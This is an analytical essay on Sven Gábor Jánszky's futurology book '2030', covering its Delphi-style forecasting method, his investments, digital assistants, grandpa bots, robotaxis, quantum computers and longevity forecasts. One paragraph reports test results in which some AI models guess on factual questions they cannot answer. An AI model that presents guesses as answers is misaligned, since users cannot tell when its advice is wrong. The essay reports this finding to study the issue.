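# Sven Gábor Jánszky's "2030: Wie viel Mensch verträgt die Zukunft?" on AI and human life

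## The book, its forecasting method and its reception

*2030: Wie viel Mensch verträgt die Zukunft?* (roughly, "2030: How Much Humanity Can the Future Take?") is a 2018 German book that presents its forecasts through the story of one day in 2030. The futurist Sven Gábor Jánszky, head of the Leipzig futures institute 2b AHEAD, wrote it with Lothar Abicht, an honorary professor of adult education. The forecasts cover what people will eat, whether they will still fall ill, where they will go on holiday and why their cars will drive them for free. Artificial intelligence appears mostly in the form of digital assistants, software that uses its user's data and situation to advise, filter or choose for that user. One of the book's inventions is the grandpa bot (Opa-Bot), a program that keeps telephoning a granddaughter after her grandfather has died. In *HANDOUT zur Keynote von Sven Gabor Janszky*,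 Jánszky counts it among the most coveted technologies in the book.

The institute published the book itself. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, Germany's national portal for library and museum holdings, lists *2030* as a 451-page book published by 2b AHEAD in Leipzig. Jánszky speaks of "my book", and his publicity usually leaves Abicht out, but the Galaxus shop listing credits both men and dates the release to 29 August 2018. Abicht also lectures on the book. According to his agency's profile, Premium Speakers' *Keynote Speaker & Trainer*, he took a doctorate in general technology in 1983, ran a research institute in Halle and came to futurology late, after years of work on how adults learn inside companies.

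*2030* belongs to a series. The first volume, *2020 – So leben wir in der Zukunft*, came out in Vienna in 2009, according to a regional business newsletter, Invest in Saxony-Anhalt's *Trend researcher Sven Gárbor Jánszky predicts* (2010). It followed a family called Seedorf through a day in 2020. Jánszky and Abicht then wrote *2025* (2013), on working life. The blurb in Galaxus' listing for *2025* promises readers life as it "will actually be", without vague prophecies about megatrends. The newest volume, *2035*, appeared on 25 August 2026 and again describes an ordinary day. The blurb in WOM's listing for *2035* is more cautiously worded, asking what such a day "could" look like and using the word "scenario", but it also promises a precise, data-based insight. The distinction between forecasts and scenarios matters because they come from different methods.

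### How Jánszky makes a forecast

Jánszky limits his forecasts to roughly the next ten years. He explained to Lisa Wagner around 2022, in *A look into the future*, that events within that span form causal chains, so that if one thing happens today, another will follow tomorrow. To find these chains, his institute interviews people whose decisions carry more weight than other people's, such as politicians and heads of strategy and technology at large companies. The institute summarises their answers, asks the same people to reassess the summary, and repeats the process. He calls the result "the likeliest picture of the future".

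This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see the pooled answers between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s. They reasoned that an expert whose answer is far from the group's either has a good reason, which the others should hear, or will change the answer. In the textbook form, the experts don't know who gave which answer, so nobody defers to a famous name, and the organiser reports the spread of the answers as well as their middle. The spread can matter more than the middle. If half a panel expects household robots in 2028 and the other half in 2040, the average is 2034, a year nobody on the panel predicted. Jánszky's procedure, as he described it to Wagner, also pools answers over several rounds, but it ends in a single picture that doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

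The scenario method deals with disagreement differently. Planners describe several possible futures without saying which is most likely, and ask whether a given plan would work in each. Much academic futures research leans toward this approach. *Trends und Megatrends als Ansatz der modernen Zukunftsforschung*, a chapter on the field's methods, describes how researchers gave up an earlier technocratic outlook and came to treat the future as open in principle. It quotes a 2013 definition by the futures researcher Rolf Kreibich, which begins by stating that nobody can predict the future. According to Kreibich, researchers can still develop sound knowledge about probable, possible and desirable futures.

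Jánszky's ten-year limit serves as his rule for when to make a single forecast. A forecaster can look for the most likely outcome as long as causal chains hold, but can only lay out possibilities beyond that point. This distinction is sensible. A chip factory takes years to build, so the people who have ordered one know something about the chips of five years from now, but there is no comparable advance information about an election or a war.

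Jánszky does not always keep to the rule, though. In the same interview he puts affordable gene repair thirty years away, and it is hard to see what chain of present decisions could reach that far. He repeats the figure in his slides *2030 So arbeiten wir in der Zukunft*, from a talk of about 2025, but marks the uploading of brains to computers as "open to speculation". So he does have a category for what he cannot forecast, but he uses it sparingly.

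Forecasts based on causal chains can also fail within ten years. They should be most reliable in demography, since almost everyone who would be working in Germany in 2025 was already alive and could be counted long before. Jánszky told Wagner that the German labour market would have 6.5 million fewer people in 2025 than in 2015, and that about 5 million jobs would be vacant. Instead, the number of people in work in Germany rose over that decade, as immigrants arrived, more women took jobs and older employees kept working. The population did age, but the effect on the size of the workforce also depended on people's choices about migration, work and retirement.

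### From the picture to the plan

The picture of the future is a product for clients, who use it for backcasting, which means planning backwards from that future to the steps needed now. Staufen AG, a management consultancy, describes the procedure in an interview article with Jánszky. A company first imagines its surroundings in five or ten years and answers questions about them, including what the value chains will look like, what part the company will play in them, which products customers will still pay for and which it will have to give away. It derives its ideal position from the answers. Then it works out the last step before reaching that position, and the step before that, until it arrives at the present.

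Jánszky criticises ordinary planning for starting from today and adding the next six months, which he calls in his slides the greatest mistake in planning for the future. He expects planning backward from the future to produce a first step that is bigger, steeper and more to do with technology. He is probably right, because a firm that improves last year's product by five per cent every year may not notice that the product is about to disappear.

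But backcasting is only as good as the picture of the future it starts from. If that picture is wrong, the plan is wrong too, and the bold first step makes the error expensive. Jánszky's example for Wagner shows the risk. He says firms that know a quantum computer will stand in Hamburg in five years should start training their staff for it now, which assumes they can be certain it will arrive. A company that had tested its plan against four scenarios would have a cheaper plan and some idea of what to do if the computer didn't arrive.

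### Builders as forecasters

According to the slides, 1,500 chief strategy, innovation and technology officers from around the world answer the questions. The slides name nine people, who come from large companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM, and from younger firms such as the AI search companies Perplexity and You.com. All nine have built or sold technology for a living, and some of them have a direct stake in what the talk predicts. For example, one slide asks what search engines will do when nobody searches any more, a change that the founder of Perplexity could benefit from.

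Jánszky's reply is better than it first looks. In his slides, he contrasts "poets and thinkers" with "technology decision-makers" and asks who determines reality, by which he means the second group. An executive who controls a research budget is partly describing her own intentions when she describes 2030, and intentions backed by money are good evidence. Her forecast about household robots rests on a delivery schedule, which philosophers and newspaper columnists don't have.

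The reply covers what companies will build, but gives much less attention to what people will buy, what lawmakers will allow and what things will cost. A forecast about daily life needs all of these. The standard cautionary example is the videophone. Dobroć and Rothenhäusler (2020), in *2000 Revisited*, a volume on how earlier generations imagined the year 2000, recall that engineers built working picture telephones but that the devices failed to catch on, against every forecast. Video calls became common only in the 2000s, over the internet, as an alternative to the telephone.

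A second round of questions does not correct an error that the experts share. Delphi rounds pull outlying opinions towards the centre of the group, which is useful when experts err in different directions. When they all err in the same direction because they work in the same industry and need investors to believe in it, the centre is wrong too, and the rounds only make everyone more confident in it. Politicians in the sample might correct this bias a little, but patients, regulators and people who do not want an assistant would correct it more.

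### One day as a forecast

Describing the future through a day in someone's life is an old device in Germany. Dobroć and Rothenhäusler open their volume with *Richtung 2000*, a film that the broadcaster ZDF showed in February 1972. It follows a Herr B. through 25 October 2000. He is a 45-year-old bachelor with an artificial heart. He wakes in an air-conditioned, soundproof bedroom and gets his newspaper by fax. He shops by steering a camera along real supermarket shelves, travels 80 kilometres to work by train in 15 minutes, and sits in front of rattling punch cards.

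The film got a fair amount right. Trains reached 300 kilometres an hour, and taking antidepressants became ordinary. It missed everything that depends on small computers and good screens, so Herr B. has no computer at home, no mobile phone and no internet. The film-makers took the technologies of 1972, made them faster, and set them in a flat. Dobroć and Rothenhäusler conclude that the film reveals more about 1972 than about the decades since. *2030* also risks revealing more about its own time than about the future. The blurb for its successor, *2035*, comes close to inviting the same criticism by assuring readers that the book's pictures rest entirely on today's technologies, early prototypes and companies' current strategies.

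There is still a good case for presenting forecasts as stories. Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, argues in a foreword to *2000 Revisited* that modelled or narrated futures are the key to shaping technology responsibly, because a modern society cannot wait for the consequences before thinking about them. A story lets readers judge a technology in its setting. Few people would have a view on the grandpa bot if it appeared in a table of expected products as a voice program with a memory, but readers have to form one when a girl answers its call after her grandfather's funeral.

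The story becomes a problem when it also has to serve as the most likely future, because every detail that makes it more vivid also makes it less probable. Suppose a day in the story contains ten separate developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. If they are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. If some share a cause, the odds are somewhat better. The day may still be more likely than any other equally detailed one, but readers will not take it that way. A morning with named gadgets feels more certain than a list of ten forecasts with percentages, and a story has no place for the percentages.

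### Money in the forecasts

Jánszky also answers doubters by investing his own money. According to the slides, readers should "trust no futurist" who does not invest in his own forecasts. The slides list three funds and more than a dozen companies, including Universal Quantum, which builds quantum computers; X-Therma, which works on freezing organs for transplant; and Neurovigil, which develops links between brains and computers. *Futurologist Sven Gabor Janszky pushes blockchain technology*, a notice from the speaker agency 5 Sterne Redner, announces two more teams, one for blockchains and one for quantum computers, which are to found start-ups and advise companies in those fields.

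Jánszky's investments are some evidence of his sincerity, because he stands to lose money if he is wrong about 2030, unlike a lecturer, who keeps the fee. He is also open about them, and told Wagner that the firm with the contract for the Hamburg quantum computer belonged to his group of companies.

However, it proves less than the slogan suggests. A venture investor can reasonably back a company that will probably fail, since a one-in-ten chance of a fiftyfold return is an excellent bet. A stake in a company therefore shows that Jánszky thinks its technology might succeed enormously, not that he considers it part of the most likely future. An investor can also profit before the forecast comes true, because the price of a holding depends on what buyers believe on the day of the sale. The slides mark several such sales, or exits.

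Jánszky's stake in a quantum company gives him a conflict of interest, because he gains when his audience expects quantum computers, whether or not the machines arrive. In the interview with Wagner, he calls the quantum computer the most decisive technology of the coming decade, mentions his start-up, and advises companies to prepare their staff. His slides list Winfried Hensinger of Universal Quantum among the experts and the firm among the holdings, and the talk closes by presenting Universal Quantum, X-Therma and Neurovigil under the heading "Connect yourself with growth!" Jánszky has thus collected the expert opinion, drawn up the forecast, sold advice based on it and bought shares in the technology it predicts. This doesn't make the forecast false, but his confidence is poor evidence for it, and the same forecast from someone without shares would be better evidence.

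The arrangement also makes the forecasts harder to score. The historian Elke Seefried, in another foreword to *2000 Revisited*, points out that every published forecast alters the future it describes, as when a warning leads people to prevent what it warns of. She concludes that forecasts cannot be evaluated, which seems too strong, since one can check whether a product reached the shops by a given year. Still, if a forecaster's clients plan backwards from his picture of the future and his funds pay for parts of it, he will have helped bring about some of the forecasts that come true.

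### Reception

Nearly everything published about *2030* comes from people with a reason to praise it. 5 Sterne Redner's *2b AHEAD ThinkTank with a new prediction on tourism* used the new book to advertise Jánszky as a speaker on holidays in space. Premium Speakers, which sells Abicht's lecture on the book, calls it "successful" but gives no sales figures. Staufen AG recommends it to entrepreneurs as a quick introduction to future technologies, in an article that also promotes Jánszky's approach to strategy. recomm's *Sven Gábor Jánszky*, a speaker profile for an industry event, calls him the mouthpiece of disruptive innovators in the German economy and says he analyses trends with innovation chiefs from more than 250 companies at an annual congress. Jánszky's institute calls itself Europe's largest in its field, and agencies and interviewers repeat the claim without explaining how size is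 measured.

Companies seem to use the books. According to the biographical note under Wagner's interview, they have influenced strategy in a wide range of industries, but the note names no company or decision. Outside the lecture trade, Becker and Sohn (2024) gave Jánszky a chapter in a volume of interviews on the economy, alongside critics of growth such as André Reichel, but his chapter was about the need for rule-breakers, the theme of one of his earlier books. *2030* appears to have received no substantial independent review.

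Academic critics have targeted commercial trend research as a whole. German social scientists have long regarded it as a business that profits from the future, and their main charge is that it is unscientific. The sociologist Holger Rust devoted a book to this critique, *Zukunftsillusionen* (2008), ten years before *2030* appeared. Jánszky rejects the charge. He told Wagner that futures research is a serious scientific discipline with degree courses and doctorates, and that his institute's forecasts are based on hundreds of pages of studies.

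The degree courses lend credibility to the discipline but not to any one institute's results. A Delphi study is credible when outsiders can see who was on the panel, what they were asked and how much their answers differed. A story about one day, by its nature, leaves this information out. Kreibich's definition also includes a democratic process in which people help work towards desirable futures, which Jánszky's method does not attempt. He asks executives what they expect to happen, then helps other executives prepare for it.

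## Digital assistants, prediction and everyday decisions

Jánszky expects a phone in 2030 to hold about thirty intelligent assistants. In the keynote handout, from about 2020, he gives each its own field, such as money, health, career, parenting, holidays, food or fashion. He writes that each will give better advice in its field than today's human experts, so the user will make better decisions. He also expects the assistants to speak like people and adapt to the user's knowledge and sense of humour.

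Jánszky was right, and early, about conversation with digital assistants, and he was also right that they would do more than talk. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that a Dot can browse the web unprompted, send email and buy things through the accounts its user has connected.

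The number thirty looks wrong, though, because a language model learns about tax, cooking and football from the same text, so a company has little reason to build a separate adviser for each. A single agent with access to the calendar can also flag that a cheap holiday falls in exam week, which a holiday bot could not. But with a single agent, one company's mistakes and interests affect every field at once. Jánszky has since moved some way towards this view. In d.velop's *The Future of AI and Digitalisation*, an interview from April 2025, he expects every phone app to be an AI app that people can talk to and that exchanges information with the others.

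Whether the assistants advise better than experts is harder to settle, because an adviser's worst answers matter as much as its average ones. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slight rewordings, they averaged 86 per cent. The questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong, so errors should be rarer in ordinary use. Models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4 per cent. An assistant that knows more than any travel agent but guesses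 when it doesn't know will usually give better advice than the agent but occasionally worse, and its user can't easily tell when the advice is worse.

### The grandpa bot

Jánszky ranks the grandpa bot, the best-known assistant in *2030*, just ahead of a kitchen machine that turns meals into medical food, but he doesn't say whose preferences the ranking reflects.

The idea of imitating the dead predates Jánszky's book. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from the text messages of a dead friend, Roman Mazurenko. Jánszky's own evidence, reproduced in his slides *2030 So leben und arbeiten wir in der Zukunft?* (2023), is a Microsoft patent for a chatbot that imitates a specific person, built from that person's pictures, voice recordings, posts, messages and letters. Microsoft applied for it in April 2017, but the application became public only in October 2018, six weeks after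 the book came out, so it supports the forecast independently.

In November 2025 the start-up 2wai advertised an app for making talking avatars of relatives. The advertisement shows a dead grandmother's avatar chatting with her grandson as he grows up. The technical part of the forecast therefore came true about five years early. Its claim about demand remains open, since an advertisement is not evidence that many families want such avatars.

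The grandpa bot in the book makes the calls itself, and this deserves more attention than its voice. Mourners who open an app decide how often to use it, but when a program calls them, a company sets the schedule and pays for the calls. In 2024, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study the ethics of such programs at Cambridge, imagined a bot of a dead grandmother that begins to recommend a food-delivery service in her voice. They argued for giving users a dignified way to retire these programs and for keeping them away from children, which would exclude a granddaughter young enough to need the calls most.

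### Measure, predict, improve

Jánszky bases his confidence in assistants on what he calls a simple *Dreisatz* (rule of three): people will measure whatever they can, they can predict whatever they measure, and they can improve whatever they can predict. He concludes that gut feeling is finished. He argues that intuition consists of data points from experience, stored below consciousness, and that computers collect more data points and calculate with them more accurately. He admits that he dislikes this conclusion because he is proud of his own gut feeling, but he finds it bearable if something better replaces gut feeling and people stay in control.

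The claim about measuring is the safest of the three, but Jánszky still overstates it. A timeline in the 2023 slides adds human emotions to usable data in 2020 and human thoughts in 2025. Emotions are plausible, and he told d.velop that call centres already detect a caller's mood from the voice and adjust the conversation to it. But no trade in shoppers' thoughts had emerged by the end of 2025, although a few patients with electrodes in their brains can turn intended speech into text.

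The step from measuring to predicting is much weaker. Meteorologists measure the atmosphere constantly, yet their day-by-day forecasts lose nearly all their value after about two weeks because tiny measurement errors grow. Human lives may be even harder to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a contest in which 160 research teams tried to predict how children in several thousand American families were doing at fifteen, including their school marks. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected since the child's birth, but their best models did only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts. Newer methods might do better, but the contest shows that having a lot of data about someone does not guarantee a good forecast.

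Under the heading "The prediction of everything!", Jánszky's slides list the chance of a burglary in a given street, the next moves of other drivers, one's own risk of cancer, and the likelihood that an employee will resign or a customer will buy. These problems are very different, in part because people can react to a prediction and change the outcome. A car's position half a second from now depends mostly on physics. Police who receive a burglary forecast, however, may send a patrol, and if no burglar comes, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented a burglary.

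A correct prediction also doesn't show what to change. That requires knowing causes, and a pattern can predict well without containing any. For example, if an employee stops volunteering for projects, software may correctly flag her as likely to resign. Her employer still doesn't know whether she wants more money, wants a different boss, or is following her husband to Munich. Forcing her to volunteer would remove the signal but not her reason for leaving.

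Jánszky's description of intuition as stored experience is reasonable, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his. It implies that computers outperform people wherever they have more relevant data. Bank software can draw on millions of loans, far more than the thousands a clerk has seen, but no computer has more data than a woman herself on whether she enjoys her sister's company.

### Buying a washing machine

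The argument holds for only part of an ordinary purchase. Suppose Anna has two children and a nine-year-old washing machine. The machine records its cycles and vibrations, and her digital assistant has her budget and the width of the gap in her bathroom, so the necessary measurements are available. The assistant can also predict the breakdown, because thousands of machines of the same model have already failed. It can probably predict which new model she would pick, too. It can predict much less reliably which one she will be glad to have in ten years, since the models now on sale have no ten-year record and she may have moved by then.

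Anna's assistant might compare two machines, one that costs €500 and lasts six years and another that costs €800 and lasts twelve. Over twelve years she would need two of the cheaper machines, so the more expensive one saves her €200. But if the shop pays the assistant's maker €40 for selling the cheaper machine and €15 for the other, the maker earns more when the assistant recommends the worse choice. Anna could then lose €200 even if every prediction were correct. If the assistant also tells the shop that she needs a machine by Saturday, the shop can raise the price.

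Jánszky expects "delivery before order", with goods arriving because software has predicted that the customer wants them. *Sven Gábor Jánszky, futurologist, on strategies for CEOs*, Swisscom's report on a talk he gave in 2023, describes companies fulfilling wishes before anyone has expressed them. Suppose a seller earns €80 on each machine a household keeps and loses €120 on each one it has to fetch back. Sending machines unasked is then profitable if more than 60 per cent of households keep them, so the seller could make money even if almost four in ten households received a machine they didn't want. German law would be an obstacle, because consumers owe nothing for goods that a trader sends unordered. The scheme would therefore need customers who have agreed in advance, which makes it a subscription guided by prediction, better suited to coffee than to washing machines.

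What Jánszky calls adaptive products are a better version of the idea. An individual product fits its buyer on the day of sale, while an adaptive product keeps changing with the buyer's situation, including in ways its maker didn't plan for. His examples in the handout are a mobile phone tariff and the car industry's plans to sell mobility instead of cars. Anna might pay per wash for a machine that the manufacturer replaces with a larger one when a third child arrives. This would bring her interests closer to the seller's, because a manufacturer that pays for repairs wants the machine to last. She would still need a way out of the contract if the price per wash rose.

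He expected these changes too early. One sentence in the handout describes the cheaper end of the market "of the year 2020" as a place of intelligent phones, passive customers and adaptive offers, which looks like a leftover from his earlier forecasts. In 2020 customers were still typing product names into search boxes and comparing prices themselves.

### From experts to filters

Jánszky argues that people will hand over such choices because there are too many of them. With every offer available everywhere, people will look for filters, as they always have. He counts teachers, editors, estate agents, shop buyers and travel guides as filters, who earn their living by knowing things earlier or better than their customers. He expects software to do the sorting faster and to each person's taste, reducing these experts to the manual parts of their jobs, such as waving an umbrella for a tour group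 or unlocking doors for property viewings.

Jánszky is persuasive about experts who only pass on information, but many experts do more than that. A heating engineer who recommends a boiler is also responsible for it when it leaks, and a customer who insists on the boiler her digital assistant chose may find that nobody is. Pupils could find what their teachers knew in libraries long before they could find it on phones, and they still needed someone to make them work.

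Jánszky also believes that digital technology ends the unequal distribution of information, so that companies can no longer steer customers as a mass. This is the least convincing part of the forecast. The customer does come to know as much as the shop assistant, but the company that runs the filter knows her habits, while she knows little about how it ranks offers. And if fifty million people use the same assistant, a small change to its ranking influences all of them. Jánszky partly concedes this when he writes that the power of the masses will really be a power of filters, and that the autopilot rather than the citizen pilot will replace the airline pilot.

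So it matters a great deal whose assistant people install. Jánszky says they will choose the company they trust most, and that companies win trust by always being reachable, sharing customers' joys and sorrows, and occasionally surprising them with a suitable present. In his 2023 slides he adds that people come to trust devices more than other people and themselves. As evidence he cites the figures "2 years earlier" and "50% more accurate" for Enlitic, a medical-imaging company. Doctors can check a diagnosis against what later happens to the patient, but Anna will never learn how long the washing machine she didn't buy would have lasted, so her trust may grow without evidence.

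Recent experience suggests that trust matters less than Jánszky thinks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed in 2019 to pay a record $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy. Yet CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that, according to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2026, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in about six weeks. Convenience and an app they already use probably matter more to them than trust, though they may also trust Meta.

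Jánszky frankly attributes the change to dominant technology companies and challengers that "want to earn money", and to users who will give up data in return for a manageable life. He doesn't consider how the profit motive might affect the assistants' advice, although he lists the contrast between commission-based and fee-based markets among the signs that an industry is ripe for attack. An assistant that earns commission has to please whoever pays the commission as well as its user, whereas one paid for by its user has only that user to please. The user can't tell from an assistant's presents and sympathy which kind she has.

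### Robotaxis

Jánszky counts self-driving cars among the bots. In the handout, robotaxi rides in 2030 are almost free, children and drunk people can travel alone, and there are 90 per cent fewer accidents. Commuters gain an average of an hour a day, which he adds up to half a month a year. That total assumes they commute 365 days a year, but with about 220 working days, the gain is about nine days.

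The safety forecast has held up well for the cars themselves. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells driverless rides in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and reported in 2025 about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company was evaluating its own cars, but it published the method and the data. The reduction across a whole country depends on how much of the driving robotaxis do. If they cause 90 per cent fewer injuries per mile and cover a tenth of the distance, injuries fall by about 9 per cent. Germany will not get near Jánszky's number by 2030.

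"Almost free" rides are further off. The price-comparison firm Obi found in spring 2025 that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, compared with about $16 for Uber. In his 2024 slides *Disruption & Digitalisierung*, Jánszky's colleague Stefan Jenzowsky expects advertising from businesses at the destination to pay for the whole ride. He also quotes the consultancy Roland Berger, which expects robotaxis in Germany to cost about 60 per cent less than ordinary taxis by 2030. A €20 journey would then cost €8, which someone would still have to pay. A furniture shop might pay it to bring in a customer, but nobody has a reason to pay it for a nurse on her way to work, and Jánszky promises the most to commuters.

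### The quantum computer that was to decide the decade

Jánszky expected quantum computers to supply much of the computing power needed for this prediction. They calculate with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer for certain problems, such as simulating molecules. Around 2022, he told Wagner that the quantum computer was the decisive technology of the decade and could handle every train movement in Europe at once. He also said that his start-up would build Germany's first scalable quantum computer in Hamburg by 2026, which he called "technologically possible."

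The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had ordered two quantum computers from the start-up Universal Quantum. According to The Quantum Insider's *Universal Quantum Subsidiary Wins €67 Million German Contract to Build Quantum Computer* (2022), both were due within four years, one running on a single chip and the other on several linked chips, with up to 100 qubits at first. DLR's project page for the single-chip machine, *Toccata*, specifies at least 50 qubits and an end date of 30 November 2026.

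That date has passed, apparently without an announcement that the machine is finished. When the company raised more than $100 million from investors in October 2026, it said it was "now delivering against" the contract, according to Photonics Online's *Universal Quantum Raises Over $100M Series A To Scale Quantum Computing Globally*. A rival, QUDORA, plans to deliver its own 50-qubit machine to DLR in Hamburg in January 2027. *QCI Update 02/2026* (2026) explains that DLR has been giving users software substitutes for some of its quantum computers to prepare them for "the real quantum compute".

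A delay of some months would be a small mistake in a four-year forecast. Jánszky's larger mistake was to overestimate what a 50-qubit machine could do. DLR expects future applications to need millions of qubits, so the machine would not have run Europe's trains even if it had arrived on time. Engineers can extend a "scalable" design, but most of the work is still to be done when they start extending it.

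In June 2026, Welt der Physik's *Größter Quantencomputer mit Ionen* (2026) described a 98-qubit quantum computer that solves some complex tasks faster than today's supercomputers. That September, ntv's *Bei der Quantencomputer-Revolution mischt Deutschland ganz vorne mit* (2026) still carried the heading "waiting for the big breakthrough".

The decisive technology of these years has been the language model, which runs on ordinary chips. At about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jánszky named three major trends to Wagner, quantum computers, a shortage of workers and longer lives, but not AI. He had judged better around 2020, when he put AI first among the basic technologies in his handout. In his 2023 talk for Swisscom, he predicted that quantum computers would make AI faster. So far, some of the help has gone from AI hardware to quantum computers. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding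 During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) describes how Quantinuum used Nvidia hardware of the kind that runs AI to track errors in a quantum calculation as it happened. Jánszky's decade runs until 2032, so quantum computers still have time, but they would have to overtake a technology that people already use every day.

### Who decides, and when

By April 2025 Jánszky had changed his emphasis. He told d.velop that AI had learned human language, which he called the operating system of humans, and did not mention quantum computers. He predicted that for the next five years AI would assist and people would decide, except in narrow cases such as steering a car. By 2035 people in companies would still decide, but they would make "not a single decision" without a hint, recommendation or analysis from AI. After that AI would take over more and more, and around 2040 billions of AI agents could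 run the basic processes of the economy and society.

Jánszky's timetable was too slow for small decisions, since agents that buy things on their own arrived about a year and a half into the five years. He could answer that he meant strategic decisions, but the boundary is unclear. If an assistant picks one washing machine out of four hundred and Anna presses "buy", she has technically decided. Something similar happens to managers. Jánszky told the Swisscom audience that in 2030 chief executives will have the last word in many companies, and wondered whether they would have the courage to go against an AI's advice. That would take some courage, because a manager who fails after overruling the software has to explain herself, whereas following it would have given her an excuse. Decisions can therefore pass to AI years before any company says so.

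The forecast for 2035 will be hard to score because the result depends on what counts as AI support. It may come true early if a spelling suggestion in an email is enough, but if support means a proper analysis, a single manager who moves a meeting without one would refute it. A fair test would specify the type of decision, such as approving a loan or closing a plant, and what the AI must contribute.

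Jánszky's picture of 2040 is fifteen years away, beyond his own ten-year limit, and he says only that it "could" happen. Given how quickly agents have improved, the software may well be ready by then. Lawmakers, insurers and owners would still have to decide whether to let it sign contracts and who answers for its losses.

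## Health, longer life and changes to the body

Jánszky told Wagner that five technologies will together give today's children an average life expectancy of 120 years. The five are gene analysis, gene repair, cell rejuvenation, replacement organs and medical food. By medical food he means food adjusted to one person's body data to prevent illness.

Jánszky words the forecast differently elsewhere. In the keynote handout, he predicts that people will live "at least" 120 years if all goes well, and in an interview with Staufen AG he gives his own children "a good chance" of reaching that age. If the average were 120, roughly half of all people would live past an age that only one person, the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment, is known to have reached. A minimum of 120 would also require an end to fatal accidents. The claim about his children is much weaker because it covers only them.

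Average life expectancy can rise while the maximum lifespan stays the same, as happens when fewer babies die. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, explains in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that this happened in the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from 47 to 73 years since 1950, but according to *Länger leben* (Österreichisches Parlament), a briefing for Austria's parliament, the years free of disease have not kept pace.

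### Reading and repairing genes

To analyse someone's genes, a laboratory reads millions of short pieces of DNA, and software assembles them and flags variants linked to disease. Jánszky told Wagner around 2022 that an analysis cost €400 and would reach the mass market within two years, and that health insurers could pay for it once it cost less than €100. The price later fell, and in 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics advertised a complete human genome for $80, which covers the materials but not a doctor's interpretation of the result.

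Germany's public insurers, however, began paying for genome sequencing in 2024 without waiting for the price to fall. They cover it in a model project for people with rare diseases or cancer, whose doctors can act on the result. They don't generally offer it to healthy people, because it is rarely clear what a healthy person should do with the result. A more modest forecast for 2025, in Wolf's *2025 ist die Erbgut-Analyse Routine* (2012), has held up well. The biologist Axel Meyer expected giant strides in genetic diagnosis and gene therapy, and Wolf added that no pill against ageing was in sight.

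Jánszky says gene repair can "literally" cut defects out of our DNA. Most gene therapies on sale when he said this instead used a harmless virus to carry a working copy of a gene into the patient's cells. In late 2023, regulators approved Casgevy, the first treatment that cuts DNA, for two inherited blood diseases. Doctors remove the patient's blood stem cells, cut a genetic switch so that the cells make the form of haemoglobin found in unborn babies, and return them, leaving the original defect in place. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported a treatment closer to Jánszky's description. They had treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor built in about six months to correct one of his own mutations.

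Jánszky counted seven therapies that cost more than €1 million each and expected affordable ones in thirty years. He was right not to expect quick price cuts, since Casgevy costs $2.2 million in the United States and another therapy, Lenmeldy, launched there in 2024 at $4.25 million. He is less convincing about who will get them. In 5 Sterne Redner's *Sven Gabor Janszky with new trend study on genetics*, he dismisses concerns about two-class medicine, saying personalised treatment will create "millions of classes". But someone still has to pay for a treatment made for one patient, and its price is high partly because no other patient can share the cost.

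### Designer babies

In the handout, trips to China for designer babies become a significant business by 2030. German women go there on holiday and come home pregnant with a baby that is "guaranteed healthy". Jánszky had a real precedent for this. According to Gulf News' *Can we really live well to 200*, a Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited humans, twins born in 2018, by altering their DNA to make them resistant to HIV.

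The scientist, He Jiankui, received a three-year prison sentence in December 2019. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has carried a sentence of up to seven years in China, so the business Jánszky describes is now a crime in the destination he chose. Germany has banned changes to the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children, since 1991. No clinic could honour the guarantee anyway, because editing can miss its target or change only some of an embryo's cells, and many childhood illnesses have nothing to do with genes.

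A milder version is available in the United States, where companies such as Orchid sequence the genomes of embryos from fertility treatment for about $2,500 each. Parents can then choose among the embryos they have, but they can't design one. German law allows embryo testing only in narrow cases, such as a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, so some couples do have a reason to travel.

### Younger cells and spare organs

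Rejuvenation research goes back to 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something like embryonic stem cells by switching on four genes. Researchers now try partial reprogramming, which means switching on some of these genes briefly so that an old cell loses signs of age but remains, say, a nerve cell. Too much reprogramming may make the cell lose its specialised function and form a tumour. Jánszky told Wagner that a way to reverse ageing already existed, cost €1,800 and would be ready for the mass market in ten years. He didn't say what the €1,800 bought. No regulator had approved a treatment that reverses ageing, and the American regulator did not clear the company Life Biosciences to try partial reprogramming in people with diseases of the optic nerve until January 2026. An early trial of this kind mainly tests safety, so a mass market by 2032 looks very unlikely.

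In later slides, Jánszky cites Liz Parrish, the head of a gene-therapy company who treated herself, and reports a fall in biological age from 60 to 22 years. Biological age is an estimate calculated from markers such as chemical tags on DNA. A treatment could change these markers without lengthening anyone's life, and only a comparison of treated and untreated people over many years would show whether it did.

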